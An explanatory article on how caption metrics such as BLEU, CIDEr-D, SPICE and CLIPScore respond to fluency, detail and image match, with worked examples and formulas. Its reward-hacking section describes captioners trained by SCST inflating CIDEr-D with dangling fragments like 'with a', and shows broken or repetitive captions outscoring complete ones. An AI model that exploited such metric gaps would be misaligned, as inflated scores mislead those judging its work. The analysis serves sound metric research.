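# How BLEU, CIDEr and CLIPScore respond to fluency, detail and image match in captions

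## Captions, references and what a caption score is meant to measure

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in ordinary language, usually in one sentence. In a captioning model, or captioner, a visual encoder turns the pixels into vectors of numbers, and a language model turns those vectors into a caption one word at a time, basing each word on the image and the words already written. A picture has no single right caption. *From Show to Tell*, a survey by Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2021), notes that a caption may name only the salient things in a picture or go into finer detail, and may or may not mention attributes such as colour.

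Researchers therefore collect several human captions for each image, called reference captions, and use them as the standard for scoring the machine's caption, called the candidate. Most of the research uses Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from the website Flickr. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the captions. Workers were told to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, avoid beginning with "There is", avoid guessing at the past or future, and write at least eight words. They wrote over a million captions, five for most images, averaging about ten words each.

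The official COCO test references are private, and an evaluation server does the scoring. Most papers report results on the "Karpathy split", which sets aside 5,000 of the public images for validation and 5,000 for testing and leaves 113,287 for training. A different group of 5,000 images, from the official test set, has 40 references each, because many metrics agree better with human judgement when they have more references. The number of references also affects the score. When Chen and colleagues scored one extra human caption per test image, BLEU-4 was 0.217 against five references and 0.471 against forty.

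Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), who introduced the metric SPICE, print a typical set of five references for a photograph of two women in a shop. One reads "two women are sitting at a white table". Another places them "in a small store" and omits the table's colour. A third mentions that they sit and "smile for the photograph", but has no conjunction joining the two verbs, and a fourth begins "two woman are". Reference captions are short, they mention different details, and some contain mistakes. COCO's instructions to its caption writers did not mention grammar.

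### What a caption can get right or wrong

Suppose a good caption for that photograph is "Two women sit at a white table in a small store." Each invented caption below makes one property of it worse and changes the others as little as possible.

| Property | Meaning | A caption that fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The caption reads as natural, complete, non-repetitive language | "Two women sit at a white table in a small store in a store." |
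| Grammaticality | The caption follows the rules of grammar | "Two woman sits at a white table in a small store." |
| Semantic alignment | What the caption says matches the image | "Two men sit at a white table in a small store." |
| Detail | The caption mentions much of what is in the image | "Two women are sitting." |
| Lexical diversity | Words and phrases vary across a model's captions | The good caption, if the model's next ones are "Two men sit at a brown table in a small kitchen" and "Two boys sit at a red table in a small classroom" |

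Grammaticality is one part of fluency, so grammatical errors make a caption less fluent. A caption can also read badly without breaking any clear rule, as the one with the repeated store does. Another caption might stop too soon, as in "Two women sit at a white table in a small store with a". It still includes every fact about the scene, but it is unfit to publish because the sentence is unfinished.

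Unlike the other qualities, lexical diversity is a property of a set of captions rather than of a single caption. Stefanini and colleagues list the usual measures, including the number of distinct words in all of a model's captions and the percentage of captions that do not occur in the training data. These measures do not depend on syntax or the image, so a model that produced random words would score well on them.

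Researchers' lists of what a caption score should measure have changed little. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, named grammaticality, saliency (whether the caption covers the main things) and correctness. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, ask for captions that are fluent, accurate and faithful to the image, focus on its most salient aspects, and balance detail with conciseness. Human raters have not always judged these properties separately. In the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, raters answered five questions about the competing systems. One asked about correctness, one asked about detail, and three asked for comparisons with human captions, but none asked about fluency alone.

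### Four metrics, with and without references

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed it in *BLEU* as a cheap substitute for human judges, whose evaluations could take months. They reasoned that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional translation. The score is the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the references, with a deduction if the candidate is short. BLEU-4, the version used in most captioning papers, counts runs of up to four words.

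CIDEr also compares the n-grams of the candidate with those of the references, but gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the dataset. CIDEr-D is the commonly used version. SPICE parses the candidate and the references into objects, attributes and relations, such as "girl", "girl is young" and "girl on court", and measures how much the two sets overlap.

CLIPScore (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image and caption pairs from the web to give matching images and texts similar vectors (embeddings). The score is the similarity between the embeddings of the image and the candidate caption, stretched to a wider range.

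BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE are reference-based metrics, which compare a candidate caption with human-written references and do not use the image. CLIPScore is reference-free because it compares the candidate with the image instead. A variant, RefCLIPScore, combines the two comparisons.

A score that uses references can mark down a good caption for its choice of words. Anderson and colleagues give two human captions of one image, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", which mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common. CLIPScore has no human caption to compare the candidate with, so any sensitivity it has to fluency must come from the web captions used to train CLIP, which Sarto and colleagues describe as often lacking detail and correct grammar. The two kinds of score can also disagree about the same caption. For example,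 a long, accurate description of the women in the shop is far from five ten-word references but may still be close to the image.

These metrics were designed with different aims and treat fluency differently. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU on the view that matching single words reflects whether a translation conveys the content, while matching longer runs reflects fluency. Vedantam and colleagues also used longer n-grams in CIDEr to capture grammar, but they aimed to measure consensus, meaning how closely a caption resembles what most people write about an image. They distinguished this from quality: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." To test CIDEr, they showed people three sentences, without the image, and asked which of two was more similar to the third. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that SPICE neglects fluency and assumes captions are well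 formed. They suggested adding a separate fluency measure wherever that assumption fails. Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to measure how well a caption fits its image, and recommended reporting it together with a strong reference-based metric.

### Comparing models and training them

The older of a caption metric's two uses is to compare finished models. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for developers who change a translation system daily and need to know which changes helped. A metric can score many individual sentences wrongly and still serve this purpose, provided that its errors average out over a test set and affect all systems alike, as Papineni and colleagues said of BLEU.

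The other use is as a training reward. The metric scores individual captions, and training adjusts the model to raise those scores. Errors in the metric may then no longer average out. If some odd phrasing scores too high, training can make it more common. Metrics are usually validated by their agreement with human judges on the output of existing systems, which does not test how they work as rewards.

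Most captioners that train on a metric go through two stages. In the first, cross-entropy training, the model learns to predict the next word of human captions. The program gives the model an image and the opening words of a reference, such as "two women sit at a", and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word the human wrote, "table", more probable. It repeats this for every position in every training caption.

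This stage teaches the model to imitate human phrasing word by word, predicting each word from the human-written words before it. In use, the model has to continue from its own words, so one bad word can lead to more. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. The model is also trained to predict words but then scored with BLEU or CIDEr. Ordinary gradient training cannot use those metrics directly, because they depend on counts of discrete words and do not change smoothly with the model's parameters.

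The second stage deals with both problems through reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished caption. The most widely adopted method is self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. For each training image it runs as follows:

1. The model writes a caption greedily, taking the most probable word at each position. This caption is the baseline.
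2. The model writes a second caption by sampling, that is, by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
3. The metric, usually CIDEr-D, scores both captions against the references.
4. The program subtracts the baseline's score from the sampled caption's score. If the difference is positive, it makes the sampled words more probable, and if the difference is negative, less probable. The size of the difference sets the strength of the change.

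If the baseline scores 1.0 and the sampled caption scores 1.2, SCST reinforces every word in the sampled caption with the same weight, 0.2, including words that contributed nothing to the score. Over many samples, training comes to favor the useful words because captions without them score lower. This process doesn't correct a flaw that leaves the score unchanged. Cross-entropy training would discourage such a flaw if human writers seldom make it, but in the plain form of SCST the human captions affect the model only through the metric.

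SCST needs to start from the model trained in the first stage, because a model that began with random words would almost never produce a caption worth rewarding and would take far too long to learn. Rennie and colleagues started from the cross-entropy model with the best CIDEr score on the validation images. SCST can also use other rewards. When Hessel and colleagues published CLIPScore, they suggested using it as a reward for captioners but left the experiment to future work.

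### Reward hacking and the two ways a score can mislead

Vedantam and colleagues expected the second use to lead to "gaming", where a sentence scores highly but people judge it poor, and they designed CIDEr-D to make this harder. Rennie and colleagues still ran into the problem. In one configuration, fragments such as "with a" accounted for much of the gain in CIDEr-D until the researchers changed how the score treats the end of a sentence.

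This is called reward hacking, which means raising a reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which is what the designers want, from a proxy, which is what the system optimises. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is extremely strict. Over the set of all randomised policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions, or here words), two reward functions can satisfy it only if one of them is constant. We therefore can't expect a useful caption metric to be unhackable, and the practical question is whether ordinary training makes captions worse as the score rises, and by how much.

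*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that suits captioning better, because it includes a point of comparison. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than a base policy. For captioning, the natural base policy is the cross-entropy model before SCST begins. The definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. A metric could rank a cross-entropy model's captions quite sensibly and still give high scores to strange captions that the model hardly ever writes. Reinforcement learning can then move the model towards those captions.

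Lower fluency alone does not meet this definition. If a captioner writes slightly clumsier sentences after SCST but names the right objects far more often, readers may prefer its captions overall, in which case the true reward has gone up. The question of whether a score can rise while fluency falls is narrower than the question of whether the captions got worse, and it has two versions.

One way to test a metric is to repeat a phrase in a caption or cut off its ending, then score both versions with the same image and references. If the damaged caption scores higher, that single pair proves that the metric can give a worse caption a higher score. It does not show whether any captioner would ever write the damaged caption.

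In the other version, a model trains on the metric, and researchers compare its captions before and after on the same test images. Training on the metric is expected to raise the score, so the test depends on a separate measure of fluency, such as human ratings or a count of repeated phrases and unfinished endings. Cause is also harder to establish than with an edit, because training changes length, content and wording at once. The score may have risen because the captions name more of the right objects, while the clumsy phrasing added nothing to it and training left that phrasing uncorrected. To check whether the phrasing itself raised the score, researchers can train the same model on a different reward, or repair the clumsy captions by hand and see whether the score drops.

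## What the formulas reward and ignore

Suppose an image has a single eight-word reference caption, "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". The candidate "a man riding a wave" is complete but leaves out the surfboard, while "a man riding a wave on a" breaks off mid-phrase. Most readers would prefer the complete caption, but BLEU-4 and CIDEr-D both score the broken one higher.

### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of matching n-grams. Papineni and colleagues clip the count, so that an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in any one reference. Without clipping, the candidate "a a a a a a a a" would get a perfect score on single words. With clipping it gets 3/8, because the reference contains "a" three times. For n-grams of length n, the clipped precision is

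$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{k} \min\big(h_k(c),\ \max_j h_k(s_j)\big)}{\sum_{k} h_k(c)}$$

where $h_k(c)$ is the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in the candidate $c$, and $h_k(s_j)$ is the number of times it occurs in reference $s_j$.

Precision alone would favour very short captions, which contain few words that could fail to match. BLEU-4 therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty:

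$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_c > \ell_r \\ e^{\,1-\ell_r/\ell_c} & \text{if } \ell_c \le \ell_r \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the candidate's length and $\ell_r$ is the length of the reference closest to it in length. The original definition sums the counts and lengths over a whole test set before dividing, but the calculations below treat one caption as the whole test set.

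Every n-gram in "a man riding a wave" occurs in the eight-word reference, so all four precisions are 1 and only the brevity penalty, $e^{1-8/5}$, lowers the BLEU-4 score, to 0.549. Every n-gram in "a man riding a wave on a" occurs there too. This caption is two words longer, so its penalty is milder, $e^{1-8/7}$, and its BLEU-4 is 0.867. BLEU has no term for how a caption ends, so the stray "on a" counts only as extra matching text.

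Repetition can also raise a BLEU score. The candidate "a man riding a wave on a wave" has precisions of 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, with a geometric mean of 0.841. The second "wave" gets no credit because of clipping, but the caption's eight words are enough to avoid the brevity penalty, so it scores well above the shorter, sensible caption.

BLEU penalizes a change of wording much more heavily. The sentence "a surfer rides the ocean on his board" is fluent and describes much the same scene as the reference, but only "a" and "on" appear in both, so $p_1$ is 2/8. The two share no pair of consecutive words, so $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are all zero. Because the geometric mean multiplies the precisions, one zero makes the whole score zero. The reference in reverse order, "surfboard a on wave a riding man a", also gets zero because none of its word pairs match, even though all eight words do.

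A false caption can score far higher than either. Anderson and colleagues compare two COCO captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". If the tennis caption is the only reference, the giraffe caption gets a BLEU-4 of 0.418, mostly because both contain "standing on top of a".

Many programs smooth BLEU to avoid zeros, for example by adding one to the matches and the totals for n-grams longer than one word. With that correction the paraphrase gets 0.165 and the reversed sentence 0.234, so the unreadable candidate scores higher. Pooling counts over a test set also removes the zeros, since some caption will match a run of four words, but the score still depends on wording. If a captioner describes the same things in words that the reference writers did not use, its BLEU-4 can fall a long way while its captions stay accurate. Vedantam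 and colleagues note that BLEU correlates well with human judgement over a whole translation corpus, but poorly on single sentences.

### CIDEr and CIDEr-D

CIDEr turns each caption into a list of weighted n-gram counts and compares the lists, separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. The weight of n-gram $k$ in a sentence $s$ is

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_{l} h_l(s)}\ \log\frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

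where $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset and $|I_k|$ is the number of images that have $k$ in at least one of their references. The fraction is the term frequency (TF), which measures how prominent the n-gram is in this sentence. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which measures how rare it is across images. An n-gram that occurs in the references of every image has a weight of log 1, which is zero. One that occurs for one image in a hundred has an IDF of about 4.6.

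The weights of all n-grams of length n form a vector, $\mathbf{g}^n(s)$. CIDEr takes the cosine between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors have the same proportions, and 0 means that the sentences share no weighted n-gram. The score averages over the $m$ references, and then over the four lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\|\mathbf{g}^n(c)\|\ \|\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\|}, \qquad \text{CIDEr}(c,S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S)$$

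CIDEr measures consensus by averaging over references, so an n-gram gets more credit when more references contain it. BLEU gives an n-gram full credit if just one reference contains it.

Vedantam and colleagues made three changes to produce CIDEr-D, each against a way of gaming the score. The original metric reduces words to their stems, so that "rides" and "riding" match. CIDEr-D drops this step to make captions use the correct forms. The original could also give a higher score to a long sentence that repeated words likely to match, so CIDEr-D adds a penalty on any difference in length. A captioner could get round that penalty by repeating words until it reached the right length, so CIDEr-D clips the candidate's counts to those of the reference. The result is

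$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j} e^{-\frac{(\ell_c-\ell_{s_j})^2}{2\sigma^2}}\ \frac{\min\big(\mathbf{g}^n(c),\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\big)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\|\mathbf{g}^n(c)\|\ \|\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\|}, \qquad \sigma = 6$$

and the final score is again the mean over the four lengths. The minimum applies only to the numerator. The scoring code in RL4LMs, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, does the same, so a repeated n-gram earns nothing extra and also makes the candidate's vector longer, which lowers the cosine.

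The length penalty is mild for small differences in length and severe for large ones. It multiplies the score by 0.986 for a difference of one word, by 0.882 for three, by 0.249 for ten and by 0.004 for twenty. Unlike BLEU's brevity penalty, it lowers the score of captions that are longer than the reference as well as shorter ones, which matters because current multimodal models write long captions.

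The factor of 10 puts the printed score on a scale from 0 to 10. Papers usually multiply it by another 100, so the 114.7 that Rennie and colleagues reached on the COCO server is about 1.15 on the printed scale. Real captions score this low because they have to match five or more differently worded references, including their three- and four-word sequences. The scores in the surfboard example are much higher than a captioner could expect because its captions are near copies of a single reference.

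Suppose first that every n-gram has the same IDF, so that only the counts matter. The two candidates then compare as follows.

| | "a man riding a wave" | "a man riding a wave on a" |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, single words | 0.909 | 0.964 |
| Cosine, two-word runs | 0.756 | 0.926 |
| Cosine, three-word runs | 0.707 | 0.913 |
| Cosine, four-word runs | 0.632 | 0.894 |
| Mean of the four | 0.751 | 0.924 |
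| Length penalty | 0.882 | 0.986 |
| CIDEr-D (out of 10) | 6.6 | 9.1 |

These figures use plain counts for the term frequency. Dividing the counts by the sentence's total doesn't change the original CIDEr score, because the cosine cancels the division. In CIDEr-D, clipping comes between the two steps, so the division does change the scores. Dividing as the printed formula does gives about 4.0 and 7.7, and the broken caption still scores higher.

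### What real word weights change

Real IDF weights are far from equal. Nearly every image has a reference containing "a", so that word counts for almost nothing, and "on" counts for little more. A stray "on a" therefore adds little to the score through the single words, but it is still rewarded through the longer runs it completes. The run "wave on a" has a high weight because "wave" is rare, which makes the whole run rare, even though the other two words are function words, grammatical words with little content.

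Invented weights show the size of the effect. The word "a" gets a weight of 0. Other common words, such as "man", get 1, as do runs made up only of common words. Rarer words, such as "riding", "wave" and "surfboard", get 4, as does any run that contains one. With these weights, the five candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D, equal weights | CIDEr-D, invented weights |
|---|---|---|---|
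| a man riding a wave | 0.549 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| a man riding a wave on a | 0.867 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| a man riding a wave on a wave | 0.841 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| a surfer rides the ocean on his board | 0 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| surfboard a on wave a riding man a | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The paraphrase loses nearly all of its score because it shares only two words with the reference, the two that IDF discounts most. The reversed sentence scores exactly 2.5 under any weights because all its single words match, which is worth a quarter of the total, but none of its longer word sequences do.

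Whatever the weights, the complete caption cannot score higher than the broken one against this reference. Each caption contains some of the reference's two-, three- and four-word runs, once each, and no others, so its cosine is the square root of the share of the reference's squared weight that it covers. The broken caption covers everything the complete one does, plus the runs that end in "on" or "on a", so its cosine cannot be lower. Its cosine for single words cannot be lower either, and the length penalty also favours it.

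Adding a second reference, "a man riding a wave", reverses the order. With equal weights, the complete caption now gets a CIDEr-D of 8.31 and the broken one 8.14. In BLEU-4, the complete caption gets a perfect 1 because one reference now matches its length, while the broken one stays at 0.867. A bad ending therefore raises the score most when most references continue past the point where the candidate could have stopped. This is common because reference writers often add where something is or what it is next to.

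CIDEr-D can also register an unfinished sentence if the program adds an end marker to the candidate and every reference, and treats it as a word when counting n-grams. The broken caption then contains "a" plus the marker, which no well-formed reference contains, while the complete caption contains "wave" plus the marker, which the second reference also has. The complete caption now scores 7.85 and the broken one 7.06, so the complete caption's lead grows from 0.17 to 0.79. The marker helps only to the extent that some reference ends the same way as the complete caption. Against the original reference alone, it makes little difference, and the broken caption still scores higher, by 8.1 to 5.7.

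In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) attribute the end-of-sequence marker's effect to its TF-IDF weight, which they say is higher than that of function words. Under the printed formula, the marker alone has zero weight because it occurs in the references of every image. The extra weight must come from longer sequences that include the marker, such as "surfboard" followed by the marker.

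In the example, reversing the reference lowers its score by three quarters because CIDEr's longer n-grams are sensitive to local word order. They don't measure whether the sentence is complete, a distinction Hu and colleagues also draw. The n-grams come from correctly written references, so a caption that matches many of them is likely to be correct within any short run of words, but CIDEr doesn't measure whether the whole sentence is correct. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than the view that CIDEr captures grammar, which persists in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on describing traffic scenes.

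### SPICE, METEOR and ROUGE-L

For SPICE, a parser works out the grammatical structure of each caption, and a set of rules turns that structure into objects, attributes and relations, stored as tuples of one, two and three elements. The program merges the tuples of all the references into one set. If $T(c)$ is the candidate's set of tuples, $T(S)$ is the references' set and $M$ is the number of tuples that match, then

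$$P = \frac{M}{|T(c)|}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{|T(S)|}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ falls when the candidate mentions things that the references do not, and recall $R$ falls when it omits things that they mention. SPICE is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$ and ranges from 0 to 1. Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or if the lexical database WordNet lists them as synonyms. A tuple with one wrong element gets no partial credit. Anderson and colleagues argue that relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that they deserve no credit when they join the wrong objects.

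An ideal parse of the surfboard reference has five tuples: man, wave, surfboard, man riding wave, and man on surfboard. The complete caption has three of them, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/5 and its SPICE score is 0.75. If the parser ignores the dangling "on a", the broken caption has the same three tuples and the same score. Errors of number and tense can also leave the score unchanged, because "man ride wave" and "man riding wave" have the same dictionary forms.

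SPICE's score for the reversed sentence depends heavily on the parser. SPICE makes every noun an object, even if the parser can't attach it to anything else. If the parser found the three nouns in "surfboard a on wave a riding man a" but no relations, this string would also match three of the five tuples and score 0.75, the same as the complete caption. A real parser might produce something else, since it is designed for normal sentences.

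Anderson and colleagues worried, under the heading "Gameability", that a captioner could raise its SPICE score by listing objects, attributes and relations with no regard for grammar. SPICE, like the n-gram metrics, assumes that captions are well formed. They suggested adding a fluency measure such as surprisal, which is high when a language model gives the words a low probability. They left it out of SPICE because they preferred a simple metric that is easy to interpret, though they thought a tuned combination of several metrics would probably model human judgement best.

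Results tables often also include METEOR and ROUGE-L. METEOR aligns the candidate's words with a reference's, accepting stems, synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches. Its score combines precision and recall, with a penalty when the matched words are split into many separate runs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its score combines the fraction of the candidate's words in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words in it.

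### CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore

CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of 512 numbers, and its text encoder turns the candidate into a vector $\mathbf{c}$ of the same size. The score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = 2.5 \cdot \max\big(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\ 0\big)$$

Hessel and colleagues multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to make scores easier to read. They never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4, so the multiplication spreads scores over roughly 0 to 1. The theoretical maximum is 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025). They also began every candidate caption with "A photo depicts", which slightly improved agreement with human judges. A captioner's score is the average over its captions.

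RefCLIPScore brings the references back in. CLIP's text encoder embeds each reference, and the program takes the one most similar to the candidate:

$$\text{RefCLIPScore} = \text{H-Mean}\Big(\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\ \max\big(\max_{\mathbf{r}}\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{r}),\ 0\big)\Big)$$

RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of a caption's CLIPScore and its cosine similarity with the closest reference, so it stays low if either is low. If the caption's cosine with the image is 0.30, its CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. If its cosine with the closest reference is 0.85, its RefCLIPScore is about 0.80.

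These formulas contain no word count, length penalty or rule about word order. We can't score the surfboard candidates by hand, because the scores depend on where a trained network places each caption. The paraphrase has no built-in disadvantage, since it can lie close to the image even if it shares no content words with the reference. Whether the broken or reversed captions have a disadvantage depends on how CLIP learned to place texts.

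### Why CLIP has little need for word order

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried training a network to write each image's caption, which would have taught it how sentences continue and end, but it learned to recognise objects slowly. A simpler model that predicted which words occur in the text, regardless of order, learned the image categories of the ImageNet benchmark three times faster. Replacing word prediction with a task of matching images to texts made learning another four times faster. They reason that very different texts can accompany an image, so predicting the exact words is harder than picking out the right text as a whole.

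The matching task works on batches of N images and their N texts. For every image $i$ and text $j$, the program computes the cosine $s_{ij}$ between their embeddings, which makes an N by N grid. The N entries on the diagonal are the true pairs, and the other N² − N are mismatches. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. It is small when the image's own text has a much higher cosine than the rest of the batch. A mirror-image loss has each text pick out its image, and training minimises the average of the two. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs.

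For the surfing photograph in such a batch, the encoder has to place "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" closer to the image than 32,767 other texts about food, dogs, buildings and so on. It can do this almost entirely from the words "man", "wave" and "surfboard", in any order. Word order would matter if the batch also contained a text with the same words arranged to mean something else, but a random sample of web texts rarely contains one.

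Whether a caption is complete affects CLIP's loss even less. A language model learns from millions of sentences that a caption is very unlikely to end after "on a", but CLIP's loss has no term for this probability. Cutting "surfboard" from the end of the caption removes a useful clue about the picture, but the remaining "on a" does not make the text match any other picture better. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) gives the lack of a language-modelling objective as the reason captioners trained on CLIPScore often write ungrammatical captions.

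Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested the argument about order. They shuffled the words of all the captions in two retrieval datasets and tested how well CLIP and similar models matched images with texts. Most models lost only a little accuracy, so CLIP's training task can largely be solved without word order. The researchers then trained CLIP further on COCO, adding mismatched captions in which they had swapped words or phrases from the true ones. Its accuracy at picking the correctly ordered caption out of five rose from 46% to 86%. The architecture can evidently represent word order, but the original training did little to encourage this.

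The original CLIP already had some preference for normal word order, since it scored 46% on that test, where picking at random would give 20%. Its text encoder is a transformer that reads words in sequence, and it can become somewhat sensitive to phrasing because certain phrasings go with certain kinds of picture. The formula doesn't determine how strong this sensitivity is or which errors it covers, so only tests on edited captions can measure it.

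RefCLIPScore may be somewhat more sensitive than CLIPScore, because half of it compares text with text. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, studied captions such as "red cube and blue sphere". On three synthetic datasets, CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50% to 56% of the time, close to guessing. But linear classifiers given only the text embeddings identified each object's colour almost perfectly. The text embedding therefore contains the information, and the comparison with the image loses it. RefCLIPScore may still not use this information, because a classifier can pick out a small component of a vector that hardly affects the cosine, and Koishigarina and colleagues tested colours and similar attributes, not unfinished sentences.

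### What each formula can register

The table below lists what could change each score, but not by how much. Lexical diversity has no column because these metrics score captions one at a time.

| Metric | Semantic alignment | Detail | Word order | Unfinished ending | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Only through words shared with a reference | Only details in the references, in the same words | Within runs of four words | No | Yes, beyond the count in a reference |
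| CIDEr-D | Only through words shared with the references | As BLEU-4, with rarer details worth more | Within runs of four words | Only with an end marker | Yes, beyond the count in a reference |
| METEOR | Through shared words, stems and synonyms | Only details in the references | Through breaks in the alignment | No | Through lower precision |
| ROUGE-L | Only through words shared with a reference | Only details in the references, in the same words | Yes, with gaps allowed | No | Through lower precision |
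| SPICE | Through objects, attributes and relations in the references | Only details in the references, synonyms included | Only if it changes the parse | Only if it changes the parse | Only if it changes the parse |
| CLIPScore | Directly, against the image | Any visible detail that affects the embedding | Only as far as CLIP encodes it | Only as far as CLIP encodes it | Only as far as CLIP encodes it |
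| RefCLIPScore | Against the image and the closest reference | As CLIPScore, with a pull towards the references | As CLIPScore, plus differences between text embeddings | As CLIPScore, plus differences between text embeddings | As CLIPScore, plus differences between text embeddings |

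## Tests that edit captions on purpose

Only experiments can show how strongly CLIPScore responds to a scrambled or clumsy caption. Researchers score a caption before and after changing one of its properties, so any difference in score comes from the edit.

A good metric should give a lower score when an edit makes a caption worse, such as by scrambling the words or naming the wrong animal, but its score should hardly change when an edit is harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) tests five metrics with harmless edits. These edits flip or slightly rotate the picture, move objects within it, or add simple cultural and economic adjectives to the caption. The paper also examines how often such edits reverse the ranking of two systems with nearly equal scores.

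Most studies report either the average score for each version or the share of pairs in which the better caption scores higher. Random guessing would give 50% on the second measure.

### Harmless rewording

Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, illustrate harmless edits with one example. The reference describes a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake, and the candidate is "a man wearing a life jacket is in a small boat on a lake". One edit replaces "man" and "jacket" with "guy" and "vest", another adds "at sunset", and a third moves the words about the boat and the lake to the front of the sentence. CIDEr is out of 10 here and the other scores are out of 1.

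| Candidate | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE | WMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 2.19 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Two synonyms | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| "at sunset" added | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.01 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Boat and lake first | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Word mover's distance (WMD) is a measure of document similarity that Kilickaya and colleagues proposed using for captions. It places words in a space where those with similar meanings are close together, then measures how far the candidate's words must move to become the reference's words. Kilickaya and colleagues converted this distance into a similarity, so a higher score is better.

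BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr scores fell sharply when the word order changed, while SPICE and WMD scores stayed the same. The reordered sentence, "in a small boat on a lake a man is wearing a life jacket", is grammatical and means the same as before, so the drop is an error in the n-gram metrics, not evidence that they detect bad grammar. But WMD would give even a scrambled version the same score, because it ignores word order. It also discards function words, so a stray "on a" at the end could not affect the score.

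The two synonyms lowered every score. SPICE dropped to zero, which Kilickaya and colleagues attribute to a parsing error or a failure to match the synonyms. Adding "at sunset", which they call redundant, changed the scores little. The phrase would be false for a picture taken at noon, but none of the six metrics uses the image. A single sentence can't show how large these effects usually are.

A similar penalty appears in model-written captions. *Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner* (2026) compares several versions of a video captioning system. The version with the language model GPT-2 often produced the most fluent caption, and sometimes the one that best fitted the clip, yet it scored lower. The paper attributes the lower scores to that version's more varied phrasing, which overlaps less with the references. Its evidence is three printed examples, and the GPT-2 version also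 overfitted its training data, so the lower scores were not all due to wording.

### Scrambled captions

González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, tested harmful edits to captions of the 5,000 validation images in COCO. For each image, they used one human caption as the candidate and the other four as references. In the shuffling test, they made three versions of each candidate by shuffling 25%, 50% or all of its words. In the replacement test, they replaced 25% or 50% of the words with random ones from a list of 1,039. The worst candidate in this test was an unedited caption from another image.

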